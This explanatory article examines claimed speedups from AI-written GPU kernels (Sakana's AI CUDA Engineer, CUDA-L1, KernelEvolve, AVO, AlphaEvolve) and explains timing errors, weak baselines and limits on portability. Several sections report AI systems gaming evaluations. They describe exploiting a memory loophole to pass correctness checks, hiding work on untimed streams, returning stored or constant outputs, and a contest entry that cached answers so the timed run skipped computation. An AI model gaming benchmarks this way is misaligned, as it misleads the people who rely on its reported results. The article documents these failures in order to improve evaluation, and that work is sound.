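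Sakana AI advertised speedups of up to 381x for one kind of normalization and 147x for multiplying lower triangular matrices, whose entries above the diagonal are all zero. The typical speedup was far smaller. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), the company's report behind the announcement, gives a median of 1.52x for the 186 tasks that the system sped up, which means that it cut the running time by 34% or less on half of them. The median over all 250 tasks was 1.34x.

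Users of the social network X began timing the published kernels, and one, main_horse, found that a kernel advertised as a 150x speedup took three times as long as PyTorch. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, quotes Sakana's subsequent statement that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that avoided the correctness check in a number of cases, as well as other loopholes in the tasks. Sakana apologized and promised a revised paper. Halfacree's article, written before the statement, mentions that the company had already discarded some early results because the system had reused the output of a PyTorch run. Sakana therefore knew about this kind of fault when it announced the system, but had not caught every case.

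According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha told Nikkei Asia that preliminary corrected gains were "closer to the 10% to 100% level", which probably means speedups of 1.1x to 2x.

The revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), came out in September 2025. It reports an average speedup of 3.13x for an updated system on the 200 tasks of levels 1 and 2. The average fell to 1.49x after the team removed the tasks it considered flawed. The team lists 88 such tasks, which averaged about 5.2x if both reported averages are arithmetic means. The team also built a new benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests kernels on several input sizes and starting values. In the main experiment on that benchmark, the best speedups were about 2.5x.

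### Timers that miss the work

A GPU works through a queue. The main processor adds a kernel to the queue, which takes a few microseconds, and carries on without waiting for the result. If the timer stops at that point, it has measured only the time taken to submit the work. For example, a matrix product that keeps the GPU busy for 2 milliseconds but takes 5 microseconds to submit would seem 400 times as fast as it is. To avoid this, the test program must either wait until the GPU has finished before stopping the timer or put timestamps into the queue.

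Time stamps fail if the code under test opens a second queue, which CUDA calls a stream, because stamps in the first queue don't measure work in the second. Code can legitimately use multiple streams, for example to run independent operations side by side, but the timer has to wait for all of them. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, excluded 17 solutions that used streams because it could not time them reliably.

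This fault produced another large false result in July 2025. Xiaoya Li and colleagues reported that CUDA-L1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels, achieved an average speedup of 17.7x on KernelBench. About a third of its programs had moved work to extra streams, which the timer did not measure. The revised paper gives an average of 3.12x and a median of 1.42x. That median is close to those in Sakana's first report. In both cases the false results inflated the average and the maximum far more than the median.

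Caches cause a smaller error. The H100, the Nvidia chip in most of these tests, has a 50-megabyte cache for recently used data. A timing loop runs the same kernel on the same input many times, so small inputs are already in the cache after the first run. In a real network, other operations would have overwritten them between runs. Having the inputs in the cache shortens the measured time for both programs but favors the one that depends more on memory. Some repetition is still necessary, because the first call may include compiling and loading code. Lange and colleagues do 25 untimed runs and then average 2,000 timed ones. METR replaced KernelBench's timer with a standard tool that clears the cache between runs.

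Very small tasks also distort the ratio. Suppose that submitting a kernel takes 10 microseconds and its computation takes 3. Doubling the speed of the computation cuts the total from 13 microseconds to 11.5, a speedup of only 1.13x. Merging five such operations into one kernel cuts the total from 65 microseconds to 25, a speedup of 2.6x, without making any computation faster. That saving matters to someone who runs tiny inputs, but it is negligible on large ones, where the same five computations might take milliseconds.

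Timing measurements can be biased even when the timer is correct. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz and colleagues (2009) tested programs on CPUs, changing the order in which the build tool joined a program's files and the amount of text the operating system passed to the program at startup. Both changes shift where code and data lie in memory, which could determine whether a stronger compiler optimization seemed to help or hurt. None of the 133 papers they surveyed dealt adequately with this bias. It is far too small to explain a false 150x speedup, but it could explain a 1.05x speedup.

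### Wrong programs that pass the test

When PyTorch finishes with a block of memory, it keeps the block and reuses it for the next request of that size without erasing it. If the evaluator has just run the reference, the block may still hold the right answer. A kernel that computes nothing can then return that block and pass. METR removed one far too fast result that it traced to this cause, and published the finding on 14 February 2025, six days before the date of Sakana's report. An evaluator can prevent the error simply by filling free memory with meaningless values before each test.

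Other tasks had answers that did not depend on the input. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the softmax of a single number is always 1. One KernelBench task applied softmax to a single number in this way. The system's kernel for this task was 124 times as fast as PyTorch because it wrote the same constant everywhere. Its source code still contains the long calculation that should come before the softmax, but never uses the result, so the compiler can delete the calculation. The kernel is mathematically correct for every input, but the speedup has no practical value because computing a constant doesn't require a GPU.

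A loose tolerance also lets wrong answers pass. KernelBench originally accepted any output within 0.01 of the reference. The entries of a softmax over 10,000 numbers average 0.0001, so a program that returned only zeros would usually pass. METR therefore excluded tasks whose outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01. Lange and colleagues did the same and also reduced the tolerance to 0.00001.

The same looseness allows a kernel to use less precise numbers than the reference. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 67 trillion operations per second in ordinary single precision and about 990 trillion in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. A kernel that converts its inputs to BF16 could therefore do the arithmetic up to 15 times as fast without a better algorithm. Many neural networks work well in BF16, so this may be a sensible choice, but then the reference should use it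 too. PyTorch users can switch to a less precise format themselves by changing a line or two.

### References that do unnecessary work

The AI CUDA Engineer's 51x speedup for multiplying a diagonal matrix by a full one is also correct, and the kernel does useful work. A diagonal matrix has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, so multiplying by it just scales each row of the second matrix by one number. The PyTorch reference did a full matrix multiplication, which for matrices of side 4,096 takes more than 8,000 times as many arithmetic operations as scaling the rows. A programmer could have fixed this with one line of PyTorch, without writing any CUDA.

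Lange and colleagues used a language model to identify inefficient references of this kind, and it flagged most of the 88 tasks they removed. Removing all of these tasks may be slightly too strict, since real programs contain redundant steps and finding them is useful. For this reason, the maintainers of KernelBench kept some of the unusual or redundant operations that METR had flagged. But a speedup from removing redundant steps measures how carelessly the reference was written, as with the Python loop in DeepSeek's load balancer.

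PyTorch also has a built-in compiler, which merges operations and generates kernels without an AI system. Lange and colleagues compare twelve of their kernels with both native and compiled PyTorch. The last column of this selection gives the speedup over whichever was faster:

| Operation, on an H100 | Over native PyTorch | Over compiled PyTorch | Over the faster of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 12.52x | 0.18x | 0.18x |
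| RMS normalization, Llama language model | 3.93x | 2.39x | 2.39x |
| Feedforward block, Llama | 1.00x | 1.02x | 1.00x |
| Block of ResNet, an image classifier | 2.49x | 2.59x | 2.49x |
| Cross-entropy loss, small digit classifier | 0.91x | 24.87x | 0.91x |

The kernel for layer normalization is more than twelve times as fast as native PyTorch, but it takes over five times as long as compiled PyTorch, which anyone can get by adding one line. For the digit classifier's loss, however, compiling made PyTorch about 27 times slower, so someone who wants the fastest existing code would try both versions. Across all twelve kernels, the geometric mean speedup is 1.97x over native PyTorch and about 1.3x over the faster of the two PyTorch versions.

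The two Llama rows matter most for the cost of running language models. Feedforward blocks account for much of their computation, and the system did not speed them up. Normalization takes a small share of the running time. If that share were 3%, a 2.39x speedup would save 1.7% of the total.

### Checking a time against the chip's limits

No kernel can do arithmetic faster than the chip's peak rate or move data faster than its memory allows. This gives a minimum time:

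minimum time = the larger of (operations / peak rate) and (bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's maintainers, works this out for the product of two 4,096x4,096 matrices in BF16 on an H100. The product requires about 137 billion operations, which take at least 0.138 milliseconds at 990 trillion per second. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 100 million bytes, which takes 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Any measured time below 0.138 milliseconds is therefore wrong.

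The same calculation casts doubt on the advertised 147x speedup for multiplying lower triangular matrices. If the matrices are 4,096 on a side and in single precision, skipping the zeros reduces the arithmetic to about a sixth, or 23 billion operations, which take at least 0.34 milliseconds. If PyTorch took 147 times as long, it needed at least 50 milliseconds. But the full product, zeros included, takes only 2 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate, so PyTorch would have been running at most at about 4% of that rate. Libraries usually come much closer to the peak on large square matrices.

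The speedup would still be doubtful if the kernel had switched to lower precision. The kernel would still have to read the nonzero halves of two matrices and write the whole result, a total of about 134 million bytes in single precision, which takes at least 0.04 milliseconds. Even if the kernel achieved that minimum, the reported speedup would require PyTorch to have taken 5.9 milliseconds, running at about a third of its peak rate. Anyone could have done this calculation on paper before running the code.

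Researchers in high-performance computing had recommended such checks for years. *Scientific Benchmarking of Parallel Computing Systems* (Hoefler and Belli, 2015) gives twelve rules for reporting performance. One is to show an upper bound on performance next to the measurement wherever possible. Another is to report the baseline's absolute performance along with any speedup, which a reader needs for this calculation.

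But the check misses most faulty kernels. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, used it at Nvidia on thousands of attempts by language models and found that it flagged few of them. A kernel that skips one step of a calculation runs faster than it should, but usually still takes longer than the physical minimum time. Hari and colleagues therefore also had a language model read the code alongside a description of the work a correct kernel must do. Without their filters, the geometric mean speedup for one setup with GPT-5.2 would have been 5.34x instead of 2.85x.

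Hari and colleagues found that more capable models produced more of these faulty kernels. GPT-5.2 often produced kernels that returned a stored or constant output, while weaker models rarely did. Telling the model not to cheat did not reliably help. When they added that instruction for GPT-5-mini, the number of flagged attempts fell in two setups and rose in two others, including one where it rose from 50 to 95.

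### Repairs, and a new loophole in 2026

KernelBench v0.1 fixes many of the flawed tasks. Its maintainers found that dozens of them ran for only microseconds on an H100, so they enlarged the inputs so that tasks in levels 1 and 2 would take 1 to 15 milliseconds. The running time of an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. They also moved steps that cancelled each other out and added an option to draw test inputs from several distributions. They still recommend reading the code of every high-scoring kernel, because new exploits keep appearing after they close the known ones.

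A contest run by GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers, shows why. Entrants had to compute eigendecompositions, which find the directions that a matrix only stretches or shrinks and the factor for each. In 2026 one entry led the ranking with 1.203 milliseconds, while the runner-up needed 7.1. Twinkle, in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, explains how. (The post says that Twinkle is the AI agent of the entrant, Matt Suiche.)

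The evaluator ran the program once on each input to check the answer, then timed it on the same inputs. During the first run, the program stored each answer under a label made from 256 numbers sampled from the matrix. During the timed run, it only recomputed the label and looked up the answer. The evaluator cleared the GPU's cache, but that doesn't erase results a program has saved in its own variables. All the answers were right, so no correctness test could have caught this reuse of stored answers.

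The best version without stored answers took 29.9 milliseconds, about 25 times as long. The stored-answer entry was no longer in the ranking by 13 July 2026. Storing answers would help a service that often receives the same matrix, but two different matrices that agree in the 256 sampled places would get the same answer. To measure the calculation itself, the evaluator has to use a new input for every timed run.

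### The gains that remain

The kernels that Sakana released in February 2025 contain some real improvements, but they are small. Hari and colleagues reviewed the kernels for 59 KernelBench tasks that are typical of language models. If their reviewing model rejected the fastest kernel for a task, they tried the next fastest. They accepted a kernel for 52 of the tasks, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.13x. They calculated this from Sakana's own timings and did not rerun the kernels to check them. The 1.49x in Sakana's revised paper comes from an updated system and a different set of tasks, so the two figures are compatible.

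Other groups have measured larger gains with similar precautions. METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks, added 14 harder ones based on recent models such as DeepSeek-V3, and gave its agent up to 300 attempts at each. The geometric mean speedup was 1.81x with OpenAI's o3-mini and 2.01x when METR took the best result from any model for each task. METR counts a failure as 1x, which is reasonable because users can keep the old code, but this raises the mean. Hari and colleagues report that, after filtering, GPT-5.2 reached 2.79x with a simplified programming language and guidance based on the hardware limits. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* reports an average of 1.56x over a default baseline on the 100 single-operation tasks.

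Hari and colleagues also calculated that if all 59 of their tasks ran at the physical limit in 16-bit precision, the geometric mean speedup would be 7.46x. No system could therefore achieve a typical speedup of 10x or more on these tasks without changing what the code computes.

All these figures compare kernels with PyTorch, but the companies that spend the most on computing use faster code. METR estimates that a leading laboratory puts about five engineer-years into optimizing one model architecture for use. It also reports that its agents could not adapt FlashAttention 2, a well-known kernel written by experts, to new requirements. That was in early 2025, and newer models are much better at programming. SyFI (2026), a University of Washington team, won a contest for kernel-writing agents, placing with both an autonomous agent and one that received general advice from a person, such as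 to use the tensor cores. The team was competing with other agents, so we can't tell from the result how its kernels compare with the best human code.

Even a modest speedup can still be worthwhile for smaller users because the search is cheap. Lange and colleagues put the cost of optimizing a kernel at about $5 for the language models, plus 1.5 hours on four GPUs. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the total is $20, the price of eight GPU-hours. With a speedup of 1.49x, the search pays for itself once the old kernel would have run for about 24 hours. METR arrives at a similar figure, 27 hours, for its own agent. But if the kernel takes 3% of a job's time, the whole job would have to run for about 800 hours to reach the 24-hour threshold. The calculation also assumes that the user has the same chip as the developers. The ResNet kernel was 2.49x as fast as native PyTorch on an H100 but only 1.34x as fast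 on an RTX 4090, a gaming card.

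## Kernels tuned to one chip and one workload

A correctly timed kernel may still be fast only on one chip and for one input size. Companies that run many models on several kinds of chip therefore need several versions of each kernel. Meta has automated part of this work with KernelEvolve, which writes kernels for Nvidia and AMD GPUs and for MTIA, Meta's own AI chip. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speedups of 1.2x to 17x on individual operations.

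### KernelEvolve's search and results

Like AlphaEvolve, the search repeatedly proposes, evaluates and selects candidates, and it arranges the kernels as nodes in a tree. A kernel's score is its speedup over compiled PyTorch, or zero if its answers are wrong. The search picks promising nodes and gives the language model their code, a diagnosis of what slows them down and relevant pages from hardware manuals. The manuals matter most for MTIA, because public language models were trained on almost no code for it.

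Compiled PyTorch isn't an equally strong reference on every chip. The paper's main example is a one-dimensional convolution, which slides a short window along a record of a user's actions and computes weighted sums. Engineers know a faster way to do this in PyTorch, which is to treat the record as an image one pixel high and use the library's image routine. KernelEvolve generated a kernel for each chip, and the team compared it with both methods:

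| Chip | Speedup over the direct routine | Speedup over the image routine |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1.77x | 1.35x |
| Nvidia H100 | 2.30x | 1.62x |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75x | 1.25x |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54x | 1.06x |
| MTIA v3 | 6.54x | 4.71x |

The last column is more useful. The largest gain is on Meta's own chip, which the team notes has less mature libraries.

Some of the other large speedups come from comparisons with weak baselines. One kernel, which shortens users' event histories, was 9.8x as fast as PyTorch in one test, but the PyTorch version handled each feature separately in a loop. In a production end-to-end benchmark, the speedup was 2x. For another test of the same kernel, the paper lists a speedup of 1.0x, although its times (0.148 milliseconds for PyTorch and 0.313 for the new kernel) imply 0.47x.

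The team also generated correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks and for 160 basic PyTorch operations on three chips. This is mainly a test of correctness, since basic operations leave little room for speedup. The paper plots progress for six operations, of which two stayed near 1x and addition reached only 0.70x.

Meta's blog post *KernelEvolve* (2026) gives two results for whole models. An advertising model on Nvidia GPUs handled over 60% more requests than a version that already used compiled PyTorch and Nvidia's libraries, and another model trained over 25% faster on MTIA. At 60% higher throughput, the same requests need 37.5% less chip time. By Amdahl's law, if the new kernels were 2.3x as fast as the old ones, they must have replaced code that took about two-thirds of the running time. That is possible, but Meta doesn't give the share. Timing errors distort whole-model throughput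 less easily than a microbenchmark, but Meta made these measurements itself, on two of the more than 1,500 models it runs.

### The same kernel on other shapes

The H100 convolution kernel shows how much can depend on the input. KernelEvolve tuned it for batches of 2,048 sequences, each with 200 positions and 96 numbers, or channels, at every position. The team then tried three randomly chosen shapes in the same 16-bit precision:

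| Sequences x channels x positions | Image routine | KernelEvolve's kernel | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 x 96 x 200 (tuned) | 0.241 ms | 0.149 ms | 1.62x |
| 32 x 64 x 512 | 0.018 ms | 0.013 ms | 1.41x |
| 32 x 256 x 1,024 | 0.055 ms | 0.060 ms | 0.91x |
| 64 x 768 x 1,024 | 0.554 ms | 1.128 ms | 0.49x |

The last input contains only 28% more numbers than the first, but with the same window it requires about ten times as many multiplications, because their number grows with the square of the number of channels. The library routine takes 2.3 times as long on the last input as on the first, and KernelEvolve's kernel takes 7.6 times as long.

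The team's profile of the tuned shape suggests why. The library's multiplication step takes less than half as long as KernelEvolve's convolution step, but the library spends 58% of its time on other steps, mostly converting the data to a different memory layout and back. KernelEvolve's kernel multiplies more slowly but is faster overall on this shape because it avoids those conversions and so moves less data. With ten times as many multiplications, the conversions hardly matter and the slower arithmetic probably determines the result.

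Meta prevents such losses through dispatch. At run time, a program checks the input's dimensions and uses the new kernel only for shapes where it is faster, and the library for all others. Users avoid the 0.49x result but gain nothing on those shapes. A new version of the model with 256 channels instead of 96 could lose the whole speedup, even on the same chip.

### Why a new chip needs new code

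A kernel that multiplies large matrices copies small blocks of them, called tiles, into fast memory on the chip and does as much work as it can with them before fetching more. If each step uses a 128x64 tile of one matrix and a 64x256 tile of the other, at two bytes per number, the pair takes up 48 kilobytes. The kernel also loads the next few pairs in advance so the arithmetic units never wait for data, and four pairs take up 192 kilobytes.

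Each processor on an H100 has 228 kilobytes of this memory, so four pairs fit. An A100 has 164 kilobytes, enough for three, and an RTX 4090 has 100, enough for two. The four-pair kernel would not start on an A100 or an RTX 4090. *A Benchmark Set of Highly-efficient CUDA and OpenCL Kernels* (2019) reports similar failures when finely tuned kernels ran on devices with fewer resources.

Instructions also change between GPU generations. The H100 introduced hardware that copies whole tiles in the background and matrix instructions that 128 threads carry out together. A kernel that uses these features directly can't run on an A100. When a kernel written for the A100 runs on an H100, it doesn't use them.

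The speed lost by moving tuned settings to another chip varies widely. In *Towards a Benchmarking Suite for Kernel Tuners* (2023), the best settings for an RTX 3090 worked well on an RTX 3060 of the same generation but reached only 58.5% of the best possible speed on an older RTX Titan. In *GPU Performance Portability needs Autotuning* (2025), exchanging attention kernel settings between an Nvidia and an AMD chip cut performance by at least 20% and by up to a factor of ten.

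Both studies used conventional tuning, so the problem isn't specific to AI, and tuning by hand has it too. In *Portable to Efficient* (2026), settings experts chose by hand were worse than autotuned ones on almost every GPU tested. AlphaTensor's matrix algorithms and AlphaDev's sorting routines also did worse on some processors than on others.

Kernels written by language models have the same weakness. *KernelBenchX* (2026) ran the same generated kernels on several machines. For the median kernel, the speedup over PyTorch on the best machine was 2.15 times the speedup on the worst. On an A100, 18% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch, compared with 76% on an L20. Some of this variation comes from PyTorch, which is better optimized for some chips than for others.

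*KernelFoundry* (2026) reran some of the AI CUDA Engineer's published kernels on an RTX A6000. On 20 single operations, the geometric mean speedup was 0.91x, down from 1.22x in Sakana's H100 results. On 20 short sequences of operations, it stayed at 1.52x. The paper warns that the two sets of results are not directly comparable, because PyTorch's own times differ between the chips. The pattern is still plausible, because merging several operations reduces memory reads and writes on any GPU, while the speed of a single operation depends more on settings that suit one chip.

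### Evolved attention kernels against expert code

Attention, which a language model uses to relate each token to the others, is a harder test than most PyTorch operations because experts spend months optimizing it for each new Nvidia chip. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested an evolved attention kernel against two of the best expert versions, Nvidia's closed-source cuDNN library and the open-source FlashAttention-4. The researchers work at Nvidia, so cuDNN is their own company's product.

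AVO (Agentic Variation Operators) leaves each evolution step entirely to a coding agent, here based on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent reads earlier versions, looks for bottlenecks, edits the code and tests it until it has an improvement. In most code evolution, a fixed program chooses which earlier candidate to alter and the language model returns one edit. In seven days without human intervention, the agent explored over 500 ideas and kept 40 versions. The reference material it started with included the source code of FlashAttention-4, a human-written kernel it was competing against.

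The search ran on Nvidia's B200 and scored kernels on 32,768 tokens at a time, divided into sequences of 4,096 to 32,768. It covered both causal attention, in which each token uses only itself and earlier tokens, and non-causal attention. Afterwards, the agent spent about 30 minutes adapting the kernel to grouped-query attention, a variant that saves memory by sharing data between parts of the calculation.

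| Test on a B200 | Gain over cuDNN | Gain over FlashAttention-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal attention, shapes used in the search | 0.4 to 3.5% | 5.0 to 10.5% |
| Causal grouped-query attention | up to 7.0% | up to 9.3% |
| 80 shapes, geometric mean | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| 80 shapes, grouped-query, geometric mean | 7.1% | 2.5% |

For non-causal attention, the gain over cuDNN was about 2% on long sequences and within measurement noise on shorter ones.

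The test on 80 shapes is good evidence that the gain isn't limited to the inputs used in the search. It covered sequences from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens, and the search had scored only eight of the shapes. The evolved kernel beat FlashAttention-4 on 74 of the 80 shapes and cuDNN on 68. But someone who already uses the faster of FlashAttention-4 and cuDNN for each shape would gain at most 3.0% on average, because that choice is never slower than FlashAttention-4.

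At its fastest, the evolved kernel reached 1,668 trillion operations per second, about 74% of Nvidia's rating of roughly 2,250 trillion for the B200. Even a perfect kernel could be only 1.35x as fast as the evolved one in that case, so a large gain was impossible.

It is less certain that the optimizations transfer to other chips. One improvement came from changing how the kernel divided up the registers, the fastest storage on a processor. Each B200 processor has a fixed budget of 2,048 units for its groups of threads. An earlier version of the kernel followed FlashAttention-4 and gave 192 units to each of eight groups, 80 to each of four others and 48 to each of the last four. The agent changed these allocations to 184, 88 and 56, keeping the total at 2,048, and non-causal throughput rose by 2.1%. There is no reason to expect the same division to be best on a chip with a different budget.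 Chen and colleagues ran new searches on some other Nvidia chips but leave to future work the question of how well the optimizations transfer between architectures.

The same method gained much more against less mature code. On Gated DeltaNet, a newer alternative to ordinary attention, the evolved kernel was up to 4.1x as fast as an open-source library. By contrast, *KernelGenBench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 only one try at each of 50 operations from cuBLAS, Nvidia's mature matrix library. The model got 68% of them right, and the correct kernels ran at about half the library's speed on an A100.

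### How long a gain lasts

The pessimistic view is that such gains are short-lived. *KernelEvolve* puts the interval between hardware generations at 12 to 18 months, and Meta warns that a kernel tuned for one generation will underperform on the next.

The software a kernel competes with also improves. One of KernelEvolve's kernels for MTIA looks up ID numbers in a table. On the older MTIA v2i, PyTorch lacked five of the operations involved and had to run them on the host processor, but on MTIA v3 it lacked three.

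| 10,000 lookups in a table of 10,000 IDs | PyTorch | KernelEvolve's kernel | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA v2i | 1.688 ms | 0.523 ms | 3.23x |
| MTIA v3 | 0.063 ms | 0.048 ms | 1.31x |

PyTorch on the new chip was eight times as fast as the generated kernel on the old one. With 50,000 lookups, the generated kernel's speedup fell from 4.07x on the old chip to 0.80x on the new one.

On the optimistic view, a kernel's short useful life doesn't matter if the search is quick and cheap enough to repeat. *KernelEvolve* reports that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and optimize a kernel for one platform, while the search takes hours. *KernelFoundry* reports a search cost of about $5.70 per kernel. The convolution results support this view, since KernelEvolve found a faster kernel for each of five chips.

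Repeating a search is more worthwhile for users who do more computing. If AVO's seven-day search kept one GPU busy, it used 168 GPU-hours, not counting the language model. At a 3% speedup, the new kernel would save that much time after about 5,700 GPU-hours of attention. A company with 1,000 GPUs that spend a fifth of their time on attention would save it in little more than a day. A single GPU with the same workload would take over three years, and newer chips would probably have replaced it by then.

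Repeating the search for a new chip still requires people to supply the chip's documentation and a way to test kernels on it. A conventional autotuner can adjust tile sizes without a language model, and KernelEvolve's convolution kernel uses an autotuner to choose among more than 20 configurations. But an autotuner only chooses among variants that someone has written, so it can't rebuild a kernel around new instructions.

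The optimistic view is strongest for chips that lack a mature library. If MTIA has no kernel for one operation, Meta may have to postpone running the model there or move part of the work to separate servers, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of network traffic to a request that has to finish within 100. A correct kernel removes that delay even if it is no faster than PyTorch would be, so for a new chip the 160 correct basic operations may be worth more than any of the speedups.

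## AlphaEvolve at Google: from faster components to total compute saved

A saving too small to interest most users can be worth a lot to a company with a very large computing bill. Google is such a company, and DeepMind has published figures for what AlphaEvolve, its code-evolution system, saves there. In May 2025 Novikov and colleagues described four uses. Their percentages measure different things:

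| Reported gain | What it measures | Baseline | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | computing capacity in Google's data centers that would otherwise sit unused | the scheduling rule in production | yes, across the fleet |
| 23%, leading to 1% | speed of one matrix kernel; training time of Gemini, Google's language model | a rule written by experts | yes |
| 32% | speed of one attention kernel on GPUs | the compiler's own output | not stated |
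| no figure | area and power of a circuit in a TPU | a highly optimized human design | in an upcoming chip |

### Filling machines that are only half full

Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers, has to fit jobs with different needs into limited space. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processor cores are free, no further job fits and the cores are stranded. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule that scores every machine with room for a new job, and Borg uses the score, among other objectives, to choose one. Let c be the processor capacity the job needs divided by what the machine has free, and m the same ratio for memory:

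score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms add up to 2 if c and m are equal and to more if they differ. The rule therefore prefers machines on which the job uses up both resources in proportion. Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 gigabytes:

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| 5 cores, 64 GB | 0.8 | 0.25 | −4.6 | 1 core, 48 GB |

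The rule picks the machine with 8 free cores. On the other, most of the remaining 48 gigabytes would probably go unused, because few jobs need that much memory and only one core.

The evidence of deployment is good. Novikov and colleagues tested the rule in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not seen, then introduced it across the fleet, where measurements confirmed the simulated gain. According to their announcement, it had been in production for over a year by May 2025. The rule also did better than a deep reinforcement learning approach, and engineers can read it. The paper doesn't compare it with a conventional search over similar formulas, which might have found a rule this short.

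Recovered capacity lets Google fit more jobs onto the same machines, but each job takes as long as before. In a hypothetical fleet of a million machines, recovering 0.7% of capacity would be equivalent to freeing 7,000 machines. Google benefits only if it has jobs to run on the recovered capacity or can postpone buying machines, and the additional jobs still use electricity. The paper's phrase "continuously recovers" means that the saving persists, not that it grows.

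Novikov and colleagues don't disclose the size of the fleet or how they combine cores and memory into one percentage. The rule considers only processors and memory, so it is unclear whether the total includes TPUs. They also don't say how much capacity was stranded before the new rule. If 10% of the fleet was stranded, the rule eliminated 7% of the waste. Outsiders can't check any of this, and the same problem affects Google's chip-placement method.

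### Working back from 1% to the kernel's share

The 23% gain comes from choosing better tile sizes for a kernel that multiplies large matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved a function that picks tile sizes for any input shape. Novikov and colleagues collected input shapes from the kernel's users, timed candidate functions on half of them during the search, and kept the other half for testing. The search changed only the tile sizes, not the arithmetic, so the gain does not come from the 48-multiplication scheme that DeepMind announced at the same time.

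Amdahl's law, applied backwards, gives the share p of Gemini's training time that the kernel took. If the 23% is an increase in speed:

p = 0.01/(1 − 1/1.23) = 0.053, or 5.3%

If it is a cut in running time, then p = 0.01/0.23 = 4.3%. The rounding of the 1% matters more than the choice between these readings, because a true saving between 0.5% and 1.5% would put the share between 2.7% and 8.0% on the first reading.

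A share of about 5% is surprisingly small, given that matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training. Other kernels must do most of that multiplication. Even eliminating this kernel's runtime entirely would save only 5.3% of training time. The calculation assumes that the average speedup also holds for the matrix shapes that Gemini's training uses most. If the kernel became only 10% faster on those shapes, it would have to account for 11% of training time to produce the same saving.

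The baseline was a rule that experts had written, which is a stronger reference than a plain Python loop. But Novikov and colleagues mention that kernel engineers also use autotuning. They prefer a general rule because engineers have to stop and retune whenever a shape changes. That is a good reason, but they don't report how fast the kernel is with autotuned tiles, so autotuning may have been able to achieve part or all of the 23%. They also don't report the absolute running times, the TPU type, the Gemini version, or whether they measured or calculated the 1%.

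### An attention kernel with an unknown share

This calculation is impossible for the attention kernel, because Novikov and colleagues give neither its share of the running time nor the saving for the whole job. The kernel is a version of FlashAttention in one configuration of a model that Google runs on GPUs. AlphaEvolve edited the compiler-generated code, and human experts confirmed that the result was correct for all inputs. The kernel's speedup was 32% according to the paper and "up to" 32.5% according to the announcement. The steps before and after the kernel became 15% faster, so the speedup for the whole attention module was between 15% and 32%.

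This is how much a 32.5% faster kernel would save for three assumed shares:

| Attention kernel's share of the job | Time saved, if speed rose by 32.5% | Time saved, if its time fell by 32.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Attention's share is larger for long inputs, because its computation grows faster than the length of the text. The edited code saves compute only if Google runs it, and the paper mentions only "the potential of incorporating" such optimizations into compilers. The baseline is also compiled code, not the expert GPU libraries that the evolved attention kernel in the previous section had to beat.

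### A circuit change that other software also found

AlphaEvolve's contribution to the TPU may have saved nothing in the finished chip. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But Novikov and colleagues report that synthesis tools, the programs that turn a written circuit description into a physical layout, independently found the same improvement later in the design process. The chip would therefore probably have had the simpler circuit without AlphaEvolve. Finding the improvement earlier may still help designers, but no one has quantified that benefit. The announcement mentions the circuit change but not that the synthesis tools also found it.

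In the May 2026 update by Novikov and colleagues, DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a "counterintuitive yet efficient" AlphaEvolve circuit in Google's next-generation TPUs. The update doesn't say whether this is the same circuit, and it gives no figures for area, power or speed.

### Why the percentages don't add up

The figures 0.7%, 1% and 32.5% are percentages of different totals, so they have to be converted to the same unit before they can be added. Suppose a company spends $1,000 million a year on computing, of which $200 million goes to training language models and $20 million to serving one particular model. Attention takes 10% of that model's running time.

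| Gain | Applies to | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% of capacity recovered | all $1,000 million | $7.0 million |
| 1% less training time | $200 million | $2.0 million |
| 32.5% faster attention | $20 million, with a 10% share | $0.5 million |

The three percentages add up to 34.2%, but the total is $9.5 million, just under 1% of the bill. The gain with the largest percentage contributes the least. Even $9.5 million is a generous estimate, because the company would need a use for all the recovered capacity. Outsiders can't fill in the middle column for Google itself.

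### Engineering time and the cost of the search

AlphaEvolve may save Google more in engineering time than in computing time. In the paper, Novikov and colleagues say it cut the time needed to optimize the matrix kernel from "several months of dedicated engineering effort" to days. The announcement, published the same week, gives the original time as weeks. Both figures are presumably rough estimates, and neither source states how long people spent collecting the input shapes, building the evaluator and checking the result. The benefit is still plausible, because every new chip needs new tile sizes and finding them slowly delays the chip's use.

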